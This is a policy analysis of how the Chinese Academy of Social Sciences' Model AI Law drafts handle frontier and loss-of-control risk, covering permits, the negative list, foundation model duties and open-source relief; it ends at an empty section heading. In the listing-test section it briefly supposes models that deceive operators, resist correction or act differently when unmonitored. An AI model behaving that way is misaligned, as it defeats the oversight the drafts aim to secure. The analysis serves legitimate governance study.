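# How the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law drafts treat frontier and loss-of-control risk

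## Who wrote the Model AI Law drafts, and what standing do they have?

The Model Artificial Intelligence Law is a proposal by Chinese legal scholars for a national AI statute. A team under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, published version 1.0 in August 2023. Versions 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0 followed between September 2023 and March 2025. Version 1.0 is written as a complete bill, with 73 articles in seven chapters, from general principles to fines. Its main regulatory tool is a negative list, a published list of AI products and services that nobody may develop or offer without a government permit.

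The Chinese government announced in 2023 that it would work toward an AI law but has yet to publish a draft, so anyone asking how a Chinese statute might treat the most powerful AI systems has had to rely on scholars' proposals. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), published by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, collects commentaries on version 1.0. Graham Webster took the text as an early sign of what some influential policy thinkers wanted from the official law. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, read the provisions on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts' worries about frontier AI were converging somewhat. Johanna Costigan instead liked the draft's attention to immediate problems, which she contrasted with the Western open letters about AI catastrophe, and hoped the final law would keep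 it.

### The drafters and the versions

When version 1.0 came out, Zhou Hui was deputy director of the CASS Cyber and Information Law Research Office and chaired the research project on AI ethics and regulation named at the top of the text. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the public record of that version deposited by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists thirty drafters. Five of them, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, also wrote about the project in English in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. They are a doctoral candidate at the University of Hong Kong, two assistant professors of law, an employee of the National Information Center (a government body) and the data protection officer of a company, Dreamsmart Group. Their paper is useful for dates and changes, but it is the drafters' account of their own work.

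Wang and colleagues date version 1.0 to 15 August 2023, while Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)* gives 16 August. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023. The law firm Akin Gump summarised it in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) as an update that specifies safety issues and the division of responsibilities.

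Version 2.0, dated 16 April 2024, was a larger revision. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters were experts from 20 academies and universities and one company, including government advisers on AI legislation. According to Wang and colleagues, the team added an expert committee on AI ethics, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for investment in AI safety. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported new provisions on open-source communities, training data and intellectual property. The open-source provisions responded to Qiheng Chen's complaint in the DigiChina forum that version 1.0 did not treat open-source models separately.

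The team released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at an AI forum of the China Law Society's research association for network and information law. In *智能向善的新解法*, the Legal Daily journalist 杨 highlighted two new features: ethics governance throughout a technology's life cycle, and a mechanism for assessing and adjusting policy as things change. In the deposit record, dated 28 June 2025, Zhou and colleagues also describe a "safe harbor" limiting liability for generative AI, support for small and medium-sized companies, rights for end users, and protections for whistleblowers.

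By the drafters' own description, much of what they added after version 1.0 helps industry. Wang and colleagues label the move from 1.0 to 2.0 a turn to "pro-innovation incentives". The whistleblower protections in version 3.0 are perhaps the most obviously useful addition against frontier risk, since a developer's staff may be the first to see that a model is dangerous.

### The basic terms

Jason Zhou and Costigan read the same text differently, partly because of vocabulary. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable general models, through misuse or the model's own behaviour. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Neither phrase occurs in version 1.0. Both belong to the international discussion of AI safety, so a commentator who finds frontier risk in the Model Law is matching its provisions to a category that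 the drafters did not use.

A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. This definition follows Jason Zhou, who used the usual international meaning because version 1.0 never defines the term, even though Article 43 places special duties on foundation model developers.

Article 71 defines AI, developers, providers and users. AI means an automated system that operates with some autonomy, serves particular goals and can influence a physical or virtual environment, for instance through predictions, recommendations or decisions. A developer ("researchers and developers" in the English translation) is a person or organisation that designs algorithms, labels training data, or trains, optimises and tests models. A provider is anyone who offers AI commercially or to the public, even for free, or who gives technical support for doing so.

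The Chinese definition of a developer covers those who engage *only* in research and development. Read literally, a company that trains a model and also sells access to it is a provider and not a developer, so the article on foundation model developers would not apply to many of the leading AI companies. The drafters can hardly have meant this. More likely, they wanted to spare pure research groups the duties of a provider and did not think about companies that do both. A legislature that used the definition would need to fix it.

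### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", and no single English word covers both. Concordia AI organised the English version of the 2023 text, DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), which Jason Zhou co-edited with one other person. The translators explain in a note that they wrote "security" where they took the subject to be cybersecurity, data security or social stability, and "safety" where the meaning seemed closer to AI safety as scientists abroad understand it. They wrote "safety/security" where both meanings seemed intended.

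This is a reasonable method and an honest note, but it adds judgements to the English text that are not in the Chinese. The same Chinese phrase for an *anquan* assessment becomes a "security assessment" in Article 26, on permit applications, and a "safety/security evaluation" in Article 39, on the general duties of developers and providers. An *anquan* incident is a "security incident" in Article 28, which allows the regulator to suspend a permit after a major one, and a "safety/security incident" in Article 51, which requires the regulator to prepare an emergency response.

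The choice matters for frontier risk because someone who reads only the English of Article 28 could conclude that hacks and data leaks endanger a permit, while a model that behaves dangerously on its own does not. The Chinese text supports neither that conclusion nor its opposite, since *anquan* would be just as natural a word if the drafters were thinking only of data breaches and social unrest. Any claim about the scope of version 1.0 has to rest on the harms the drafters list and the measures they require.

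### No official force

The drafts are not legally binding. Each is presented as a proposal, and the drafters left the date of entry into force blank in Article 72 of version 1.0. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview from 2026, states that the Model Law has no legal effect, and neither does the rival Scholars' Draft of March 2024. Only the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee can pass national laws in China, usually on bills prepared by the State Council (the country's cabinet) or another official body.

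Scholars' drafts can still influence legislation. The drafters said version 1.0 was meant as a reference for legislative work, and Webster noted that such proposals sometimes feed directly into an official draft. Others have little effect, and his example was the scholars' draft that preceded the Personal Information Protection Law. The CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua (not to be confused with Zhou Hui) later recounted that a government office asked a team of scholars to work on the subject in the early 2000s. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. When officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the old draft no longer fitted, and little of it is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021.

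Wang and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from the same history, citing the Personal Information Protection Law as proof that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation. Both accounts can be right, because scholars may advise officials for fifteen years and have real influence even if their original text is never adopted. But people who use the Model Law to forecast Chinese policy on frontier risk quote its text, and on this precedent the text is less likely to survive than the scholars' influence. Version 1.0 is already more than three years old, and AI changes faster than data protection did.

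The precedent is also discouraging for one of the drafters' central ideas, a single national AI authority, which they call the National AI Office in version 1.0. Mingli Shi pointed out in the DigiChina forum that scholars such as Zhou Hanhua had likewise argued for a new agency for personal data. But supervision remained split among several regulators after 2021. Legal 500 describes a similar arrangement for AI in 2026, with many agencies coordinated by the Cyberspace Administration of China and no dedicated AI regulator.

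### The official AI law up to December 2026

The official project has moved slowly. Wang and colleagues record that the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both list a draft AI law among the bills to submit to the NPC Standing Committee. The Standing Committee made a weaker commitment in its own 2024 plan, which listed projects on the "healthy development" of AI for preparatory deliberation, a category for bills that it may take up if they are ready. Legal 500 reports that AI legislation appeared again in the NPC's plans for 2025 and 2026.

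In March 2026 the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The State Council and the Standing Committee released their legislative plans for the year on 11 May. *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (李, 2026), which reprints a Legal Daily interview, quotes both plans. The State Council wrote of speeding up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee asked the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting and said it would schedule deliberation as circumstances allowed, but it gave no date.

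Zhi Zhenfeng, one of the two scholars in that interview, works at CASS like Zhou Hui. He described China's path as making separate rules for separate fields first, then a unified law once conditions are ripe. He said this depends on how well lawmakers understand the way AI develops, its uses in industry, and the existing rules and regulatory practice. Two years earlier, however, 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), who edited a journal symposium, wrote in *人工智能法* that most academics favoured faster legislation, although its aims, structure and specific rules remained in considerable dispute. Zhou Hui contributed to that symposium, as did Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, who led the work on the Scholars' Draft.

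Some later signs of progress on the AI Law are weaker than they look. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a news item of 31 July, has a headline promising that the state planning agency will speed up the law. In the remarks the item reports, the agency's spokesman discusses risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but does not mention a bill.

Lawmakers have meanwhile addressed AI through separate changes to existing laws. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI. According to Legal 500, the article supports innovation and calls for stronger ethics governance, risk prevention and security supervision, but doesn't set detailed duties for companies. In August 2026, the Standing Committee took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

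Provinces and cities are even more active in AI legislation. In *AI立法地方探路* (17 October 2026), the state news weekly Outlook (瞭望) reported bills at various stages in Jiangsu and Guangdong provinces and in cities such as Hangzhou, Nanjing and Guangzhou. Zhang Linghan told the magazine that these local laws were scouting the way for national legislation. Other interviewees stressed that local laws cannot settle some questions, including who bears responsibility for AI and what rights citizens have against it. The article still treats a comprehensive national law as yet to come.

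The Standing Committee closed its next session on 6 November 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, along with the ratification of an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. No official AI bill appears in the public record since then. As of early December 2026, China has no comprehensive AI statute and no published official draft to compare with the Model Law.

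## How does the negative list work, and would it catch a dangerous model?

Under Version 1.0, the national AI authority could put a dangerous model on the negative list but would not have to. Article 23 of *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (DigiChina, 2023) requires permits for AI products and services on the list and filing for the rest. To file, a provider registers the product with the authority within ten working days of launch and submits, among other things, its own safety assessment. China already uses filing widely, and Wang and colleagues report more than 2,500 entries on the Cyberspace Administration's algorithm registers by August 2024.

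The negative list does not ban what it covers. In DigiChina's forum on version 1.0, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart noted that the draft has no list of prohibited applications. Johanna Costigan, writing in the same forum, described the negative list as covering firms and services that are "off-limits", which is further from the text.

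### From application to permit

Article 24 requires a permit before research and development begins, as well as before release. This is the design's best feature for frontier risk, because someone could steal a model, or the model could misbehave on the developer's own computers, before release. Article 24 also applies to activities regardless of who carries them out, so a company that both trains and sells a listed model needs a permit despite the flaw in the draft's definition of a developer.

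Article 25 requires the applicant to be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. The applicant needs specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance, and working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review. It also needs "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, an emergency plan suited to the risks, and adequate premises and funding. A foreign developer would have to set up a Chinese company headed by a Chinese citizen before it could apply.

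Most of these conditions concern the applicant's organisation. Only the one on technical safeguards comes close to addressing the model itself, and version 1.0 attaches no test to it. The draft lists no dangerous capabilities to measure and specifies no result that would require a refusal. Article 26 calls for an *anquan* assessment report, but the applicant submits it, and no rule requires outside evaluators to write it. If the permit is for research and development, the model may not exist yet, so the report can cover little beyond the developer's plans. The evidence that matters comes after training, when people can test what the model does. The text leaves unclear whether the developer then needs a second permit to offer the model or whether one permit can cover both stages, but frontier models ought to need a separate permit for each.

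Under Article 27, the authority has ten working days for a preliminary check of the papers and 45 days to decide, which it can extend once by ten days. In the Chinese text, both periods start when the authority accepts the application, so they overlap and the longest wait is 55 days. The authority must give written reasons for a refusal. The article has no rule for a missed deadline.

Article 29 requires permit holders to apply again when technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk. This is sensible, since developers keep changing their models after release. But the holder is the first to judge whether the risk has changed, and applying again may mean another wait of up to 55 days. That is not long for judging a frontier model from scratch, but it is very long for a company that ships an update every month, so the holder has an obvious reason to decide that the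 risk hasn't changed.

Article 28 also lets the authority suspend a permit when the holder has broken the law and there has been a major *anquan* incident, a series of incidents or a series of penalties. The authority may revoke the permit if the holder misses the deadline for corrections, or if another incident or penalty follows the suspension. Read literally, the article requires a violation, so if a developer followed every rule and its model still did something alarming, the authority would have to rely on Article 54, which gives it a general power to summon companies over significant risks and order them to suspend the activity.

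The public has a small role. Article 30 requires permit holders to display their permit number on the product. Article 31 lets anyone report unlawful work on listed AI, and Article 32 lets anyone with doubts about listed AI ask the authority for an explanation.

Article 73 requires the authority to publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect, so companies would have some warning. The authority only has to publish later revisions promptly. Version 1.0 has no transition rule for models already in use when the authority adds their category to the list. On a literal reading of Article 24, their providers would be breaking the law at once. The authority would presumably give them some time in practice, but a regulator may well leave a popular product off the list if the alternative is to outlaw it overnight.

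### The listing test

Under Article 23, the authority is to weigh both how important the AI is to economic and social development and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired or used it. The harm may be to national security, the public interest, the rights of individuals and organisations, or economic order.

The Model Law drafters took this formula almost word for word from Article 21 of the 2021 Data Security Law, which classifies data by importance and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally acquired or used it. They added attacks and economic order, and dropped leaks.

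The formula suits data, which do nothing by themselves and become dangerous when the wrong person gets access to them. AI systems can act on their own, as the drafters recognised by including autonomy in their definition of AI. Yet every event in the listing test is something that people do to a system or with it. A model that deceives its operators, or resists correction when nobody has attacked it, fits none of these events. Loss of control is therefore not a reason for listing under this test.

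The negative list covers misuse better. The Chinese text lists illegal acquisition and illegal use separately, so it would also cover a paying customer's use of a model to design a weapon. The English translation, "illegally acquired and utilized", might suggest that it covers only use by someone who obtained the AI illegally.

A regulator worried about loss of control could use this test to list a frontier model anyway. The abilities that would make a model hard to control, such as hacking and long-range planning, would also be useful to criminals, so a list drawn up with misuse in mind would probably include most of the models that raise concerns about loss of control. The test also covers how severe the harm from an attack or misuse would be but not how likely it is, so a developer could not avoid the list by pointing to its excellent security. The authority could define an entry by the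 amount of computing power used in training, so a developer would know before training begins that it needs a permit.

So the gap in the test may affect what officials look for after listing a model more than which models they list. A regulator that listed a model because hackers might steal it will ask about access controls and encryption, but has no particular reason to ask whether the model behaves differently when it detects that nobody is monitoring it. Article 50 requires listed providers to ensure that humans can intervene or take over while a system runs, but people will only step in if somebody has noticed a problem.

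### The fine for acting without a permit

Under Article 63, the authority orders anyone who develops or offers listed AI without a permit to stop, and fines them up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. For a company with revenue of 10 billion yuan, the maximum fine is 400 million yuan. A laboratory with no revenue that year would pay no fine, even if it had raised billions from investors and spent them on training.

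The authority could still order that laboratory to stop, and for frontier risk this is the more important sanction. But the authority would first have to learn of the training. A laboratory that ignores the permit rule is unlikely to disclose it, and the filing duty does not begin until a provider offers a product or service.

The draft already contains a better penalty in Article 61, which punishes breaches of Articles 34 to 51. In serious cases, it allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan as an alternative to the 4%, along with fines of up to 1 million yuan for the managers responsible. The 50 million yuan maximum is higher than the 4% for any company with revenue below 1.25 billion yuan. Article 61 doesn't cover breaches of Article 24, so a small company might pay more for seriously neglecting its technical documentation than for training a listed model without a permit. The authority shouldn't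 have to get round this by charging the company with breaching the other duties of listed developers, though it sometimes could.

Article 63 also cites the wrong provision. It punishes violations of Article 32, which gives the public a right to ask for explanations, but the drafters must have meant Article 24. The error is in the Chinese original, not just the translation. The Chinese text of Article 64 has a similar error, citing Article 42 for a duty that is in Article 49. These errors are probably left over from an earlier numbering, and any legislature would correct them.

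### What the later versions kept, and the case for a list

The drafters have kept the basic design in later versions. The deposit record of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) describes a licensing and registry system based on a negative list, and Zhou and colleagues describe version 3.0 in much the same terms. Neither description covers the listing test, the contents of the list or the fine, so it is unclear whether the above criticisms of version 1.0 also apply to its successors.

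Zhou Hui gave more detail about version 2.0 in the 2024 journal symposium *人工智能法*. Research and provision on the negative list still need a permit in advance. For unlisted products, providers have to file only if the product reaches a certain number of users, and those who only do research and development do not have to file. Zhou defends this as a way to cut costs while still guarding against the key risks.

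That may be a reasonable trade-off for ordinary software, but the number of users is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A very capable model with a few hundred expert customers could stay under the threshold. If the list also missed it, the authority would receive neither an application nor a filing. Under version 1.0, the authority would at least have learned of the model within ten working days of launch.

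The system therefore depends on the list, which version 1.0 does not include. In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou objected that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact composition, and that the draft did not specify how officials would develop it or how it would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi worried that a long or vague list could hold back the technology, and said that the draft lacked details or criteria. This is slightly unfair, since Article 23 does have criteria, but they are so general that an official could use them to justify a list of three items or three hundred. For frontier risk, the danger is a list that is too narrow, and the draft does just as little to prevent that.

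The drafters' case for the design is mainly about predictability. Jason Zhou reports that they wanted to balance development with safety while treating safety as a minimum requirement. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, thought consumers' distrust was holding the industry back, and argued that clear obligations improve the business environment. At the symposium, Zhou Hui compared the list with schemes that sort all AI into risk classes. He argued that if the standards for the classes are unclear, companies cannot plan and their compliance costs rise. With a list, a company can look up whether it needs a permit.

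This is a good argument for a list with precise entries. It is weaker for frontier models, because developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, which makes precise entries hard to write. Leaving the entries to a regulator also makes sense, since a threshold written into a statute in 2023 would be badly out of date by now. But neither point justifies leaving a whole category of harm out of the statute. The drafters could have kept the list flexible and still told the authority to consider harm a model might cause on its own.

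### The rival design: "critical AI"

The Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), also grades AI by its importance and by the harm it may cause to national security, the public interest and people's rights. Its Article 61 has no condition about attack or illegal use, so harm from a model's own behaviour counts like any other harm. The Model AI Law could easily have taken the same approach.

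They reject a general permit system. Under their Article 49, a developer needs a licence only where another law or regulation requires one. They replace the negative list with a category of "critical AI", which covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use. The authorities decide what belongs in the category and notify the provider, who must register within seven working days.

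Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security management body, name a responsible person, assess risks at least once a year, report the results and keep an emergency plan. The authorities must carry out regular assessments, random inspections and tests, and organise emergency drills. A separate article requires developers of general-purpose AI to ensure safety through "value alignment" (making a system's goals match human values) and to report regular safety assessments. This article addresses the model's own behaviour more directly than any of the permit conditions in version 1.0.

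Zhang Linghan argues that this approach frees ordinary developers from heavy duties and concentrates supervision where it is needed. In the same *人工智能法* symposium, she describes China as a leading country that is still catching up, and repeats the saying that not developing is the greatest insecurity. Wang and colleagues, who helped draft the Model Law, describe the rival Scholars' Draft as a shift away from barriers to entry, with compliance duties only after designation. That slightly overstates the difference, because the Scholars' Draft requires every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product, whether or not it has been designated critical.

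The Scholars' Draft gives up the chance to stop a project before it starts. Its special duties begin once the authorities have identified a model as critical, and if "scale of use" is a necessary part of the threshold, a model that nobody outside the company uses may never qualify. Article 95 also exempts scientific research and free open-source AI altogether. Han Xuzhi, another of the drafters, explains in the symposium that university laboratories should not have to carry the duties of companies, and that development counts only if it is meant to lead to a product or service. The exemption is reasonable for a university laboratory, but a company that trained a very powerful model purely for its own research could also claim it. So could a company that gave such a model away as open source, even though an open release is the hardest kind to reverse if the model turns out to be dangerous.

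The Scholars' Draft is stronger than the Model Law on fines. It allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for serious violations of any of its provisions, so a laboratory with no revenue could still be fined. Its enforcement is also more realistic because it relies on existing government departments, whereas the Model Law needs a new national authority that can judge frontier models within weeks. Given how supervision of personal data turned out, China may never create that authority.

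If a competent authority existed, the Model Law's permit would protect against loss of control better than the Scholars' Draft would, because the permit applies while a model is still in development. Under a weak authority, the permit could easily become a paperwork check, and the inspections and repeated tests in the Scholars' Draft would probably reveal more. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a permit before training for models above a computing threshold, and a second decision after evaluators have tested the finished model. It could also leave the condition about attacks out of the test for listing.

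## What must developers of foundation models do?

Article 43 of version 1.0 gives developers of foundation models six duties, which apply even to models that need no permit. In DigiChina's translation, the article leaves much of the detail to "national regulations" outside the draft.

| Duty | What a developer would have to do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Run a system to prevent, monitor and handle risks to national security, the public interest, people's rights and economic order | Safety |
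| Model and data management | Presumably, keep track of model versions and training data, and control who can change them | Safety and accountability |
| Rules of use | Write fair terms that set out each party's duties, and not abuse a dominant market position | Competition |
| Help for other firms | Assist the companies that build on the model in meeting their own duties | Accountability |
| Action against violators | Stop serving developers and providers that seriously break the law, or take similar measures | Safety |
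| Outside supervision | Set up an independent body with mostly external members, and publish a social responsibility report every year | Accountability |

Four of the six duties in Article 43 closely follow Article 58 of the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which requires the largest internet platforms to run a compliance system, set fair rules for the businesses that use them, stop serving serious violators, and accept supervision by an outside body and the public. In the DigiChina forum, Qiheng Chen wrote that the draft recognises the "gate-keeper" role of foundation model companies, on which other firms depend. This borrowing from platform regulation explains why so much of Article 43 is about a developer's dealings with other businesses, but treating those businesses fairly does not prevent a developer from training a dangerous model.

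The duty to manage risk is the most useful of the six against frontier risk. Unlike the test for the negative list, it has no condition about attacks or illegal use, so it also covers harm from a model's own behaviour. But the article doesn't specify what the developer must look for. A company could have a risk management system and never check whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

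Article 43's duty to act against violators covers developers and providers, while version 1.0 defines users as a separate group. A foundation model developer would therefore have to cut off a business customer that seriously broke the law, though the article does not expressly require it to cut off a person who used the model to write malware. The article also does not require the developer to wait for an official finding before acting. This allows a quick response, but a dominant company could use the duty as an excuse to drop a competitor.

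Chen thought the duty to help other firms would stop developers from using contract terms or business secrets to escape responsibility. He was probably too optimistic about business secrets, because Article 38 requires developers to share their risk assessment records with providers only while protecting trade secrets, and a developer could claim that its most revealing test results are trade secrets.

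### The outside supervisory body

The external body is the most ambitious part of Article 43 because it would involve outsiders in a model's development, not just its sale. The draft does not specify who chooses the members, who pays them or what they may see, so presumably the company would decide all three.

If the independent body's members concluded that a training run was too dangerous to continue, the draft would not require the company to stop, reply to them or tell the regulator. The authority could fine a developer for never setting up the body, but not simply for ignoring its advice. The draft's wording more naturally makes the developer responsible for publishing the yearly report, although Jason Zhou of Concordia AI described the report as the body's work. If the developer is responsible, the outside members would have no guaranteed way to reach the public.

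Zhou Hui, the lead drafter, has made much the same criticism of the outside bodies that AI companies already have. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, a 2024 article on foundation model risk in *Law and Economy* (财经法学), he warns that external experts and supervisory committees may lack the power and resources to influence a company's decisions. He wants the government and industry associations to set up supervisory bodies of experts, scholars and consumer representatives to inspect companies regularly. This would improve on Article 43 because the company would no longer create its own supervisor. A simpler fix would be to require the existing body to send any serious objection to the national AI authority, which can already order a suspension.

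According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2025), Article 70 of Version 3.0 also protects people who report potential major harms or the deliberate distortion of safety assessments. It bans retaliation and requires the government to open dedicated reporting channels. An employee could therefore report a bad test result directly to the regulator, but only if the company had run the test.

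### Which models, and which tests?

Version 1.0 does not define "foundation model" or set a threshold of size or capability. Zhou Hui's article uses the term broadly. Its examples include BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and it cites a count of more than 330 known foundation models worldwide by April 2024. If Article 43 covered all of them, a university group with a small language model would need its own external supervisory body. Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law avoids this problem by covering only platforms with huge numbers of users and complex businesses, but Article 43 does not carry over that limit.

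It is also unclear which duties apply when one company adapts another's model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates foundation model providers from fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators and deployers. Version 1.0 counts anyone who only trains or optimises models as a developer, so a fine-tuner might owe all six duties or none.

The EU's AI Act has both a threshold and compulsory tests. According to an unofficial summary, *EU AI Act*, developers of all general-purpose models must provide documentation, give information to downstream firms, comply with copyright law and summarise the training content. Developers who use more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) in training must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. They must also notify the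 European Commission when developing such a model, according to Verdict, a trade publication. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The EU's approach is better suited to frontier risk because a compulsory evaluation can produce evidence that the company would have preferred not to look for. However, computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a capable model could fall below the EU's threshold. The Model Law's external body, which has no equivalent in the AI Act, could be a valuable addition if its members saw the results of such evaluations, but Article 43 provides none for them to see. Version 1.0 requires safety evaluations elsewhere but does not name any dangerous capability that they must cover.

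### What worries the lead drafter

Zhou Hui's article gives the fullest account of how he thinks about foundation models. He identifies four features of the risk:

- It is hard to detect, because nobody can easily explain what happens inside a model. A model that learns from biased loan records, for example, may go on to treat applicants unfairly.
- The models are open to attack. Attackers can poison them or fool them with tiny changes to the input.
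- The risk spreads across uses. A chatbot for everyday questions may give bad medical advice, and a model may reveal personal data that it memorised in training.
- The models over-generalise and produce improper output, such as stereotypes about minorities.

Zhou's examples are real problems, but none involves a model that works against its operators. He does describe OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risk, which tracks model autonomy as well as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He mentions Google DeepMind's evaluations of dangerous capabilities and alignment too. But he presents these as examples of what companies already do, and doesn't return to autonomy when he proposes remedies.

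He proposes three kinds of remedy. Regulators and society should put pressure on companies through legal duties, liability rules and outside audits. The state should reward spending on safety. Companies should also become more capable, with better safety tools, more adversarial testing and better-informed users. He hopes that outside checks will limit the misuse of frontier models, but the topics he suggests for audits are data protection, user privacy and algorithmic fairness.

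Zhou cites a 2023 statement in which nearly twenty AI scientists and governance experts called on developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. He argues that spending on this scale would be a heavy burden for developers, and concludes that the state should share the cost through the tax system. He does not propose a legal minimum, although Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists minimum funding levels among the safety topics that Chinese experts had recently discussed.

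This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic risk was not Zhou's main concern in 2024, but much weaker evidence that he dismisses it. The article is about how companies govern themselves, so it focuses on incentives, and someone who favours tax credits can still want the law to require tests. Zhou is also only one of many drafters.

His best argument applies to frontier risk more strongly than he recognises. He writes that companies work hard to prevent illegal output and privacy leaks, because these bring penalties and drive users away, but neglect subtler problems that are expensive to fix and do them little immediate harm. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company and may never happen, so companies have even less incentive to prepare for one.

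### Tax relief and the later versions

Zhou's article also suggests how the tax relief for safety spending, which version 2.0 introduced, could work. Companies would subtract part of their spending on safety tools and protective technology from their tax bill, or deduct more than they spent from taxable income. The spending would have to meet national standards and be open to inspection. Companies would have to disclose how much they spent and on what, and would be penalized for false reports. Zhou's precedent is China's existing tax credit for equipment that protects the environment, saves energy or makes workplaces safer.

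Tax relief is a reasonable way to get more safety research out of a profitable company. Some frontier developers lose a great deal of money, and it does much less for them because they have no tax bill to reduce. Because *anquan* means security as well as safety, a company could also claim the credit for content filters and firewalls that it would have bought anyway. Zhou partly anticipates this, since he wants the relief to favour problems that companies neglect. Whether the credit supported work on frontier risk would depend on the national standards, and officials could include evaluations of dangerous capabilities in them.

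Zhou reports that version 2.0 requires foundation model developers to have systems for managing risk, models and data, to commit the necessary resources to safety, and to deal with violations by those who build on their models. The resource requirement goes beyond Article 43 of version 1.0, though Zhou gives no minimum amount. His summary does not mention the external body, but it is too brief to show that the drafters removed it.

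Zhou's symposium piece suggests reducing developers' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models. This would make training data easier to obtain but somewhat weaken privacy, and it would not improve frontier safety.

In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that the CASS Model Law and the rival Scholars' Draft both have special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. This fits the Scholars' Draft's threshold for foundation models. In the case of the Model Law, she may have meant the number of users above which version 2.0 requires filing, so her remark does not show that the drafters added a capability threshold.

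*AI Safety in China* judged that version 3.0 did not significantly refine the earlier safety proposals, perhaps because the drafters thought them sufficient. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe tax incentives and third-party evaluation as support for small and medium-sized companies. Small companies may well need the help, but they are unlikely to train the most dangerous models.

### Open-source models

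Version 1.0 encourages open-source platforms and communities, but its duties are the same for open and closed models. Qiheng Chen objected that open-source models may come from researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance work. He added that such models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant firms, which typically keep their best models closed.

The drafts treat open-source developers leniently. According to Zhou, version 2.0 allows those who provide free, open-source AI to have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. It also provides for compliance guidance specific to open-source projects and encourages the government to buy open-source products that meet national standards. Version 3.0 adds a definition of open-source AI. Its Article 21 lets developers train open-source models on copyrighted online data unless the creators opt out, according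 to *AI Safety in China*. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes this as clarifying fair use.

Chen was worried about researchers without money, and these changes address much of that complaint. But as Zhou describes it, the relief depends on whether a model is free and open, not on who made it. Unless the conditions exclude large technology companies, one that releases its most capable model for free would get the same relief, even though it can afford to test the model first.

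Open release also makes one of the duties in Article 43 almost impossible to perform. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the law, but no developer can take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once people have downloaded them. Han Xuzhi acknowledges in the symposium that open-source providers can hardly control what others do with their models, and gives this as a reason for the exemption in the Scholars' Draft. It makes sense not to blame a developer for what it cannot prevent. But the developer can still decide whether to release the model, so its lack of control afterwards is also an argument for stricter testing beforehand.

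Since the drafters added this relief, official guidance has begun to address the risks of open-weight models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the 2025 version of China's AI safety framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks. The framework warns that defects in an open model can spread to systems built on it, and that such models can help criminals. Alibaba, which releases many open models, argued in a 2025 report with a government standards institute that licences for open-source AI may need stricter limits on use than those for ordinary software (*AI Safety in China*), but criminals would ignore these limits.

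In July 2026, Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI amid speculation that safety concerns might force regulators to restrict open release, according to Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026). A legislature could respect that commitment and still limit the relief for open-source models to those below a capability threshold. The EU similarly excludes models with systemic risk from its open-source exemptions.

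## Do the drafts deal with loss of control, or mainly with content, data and rights?

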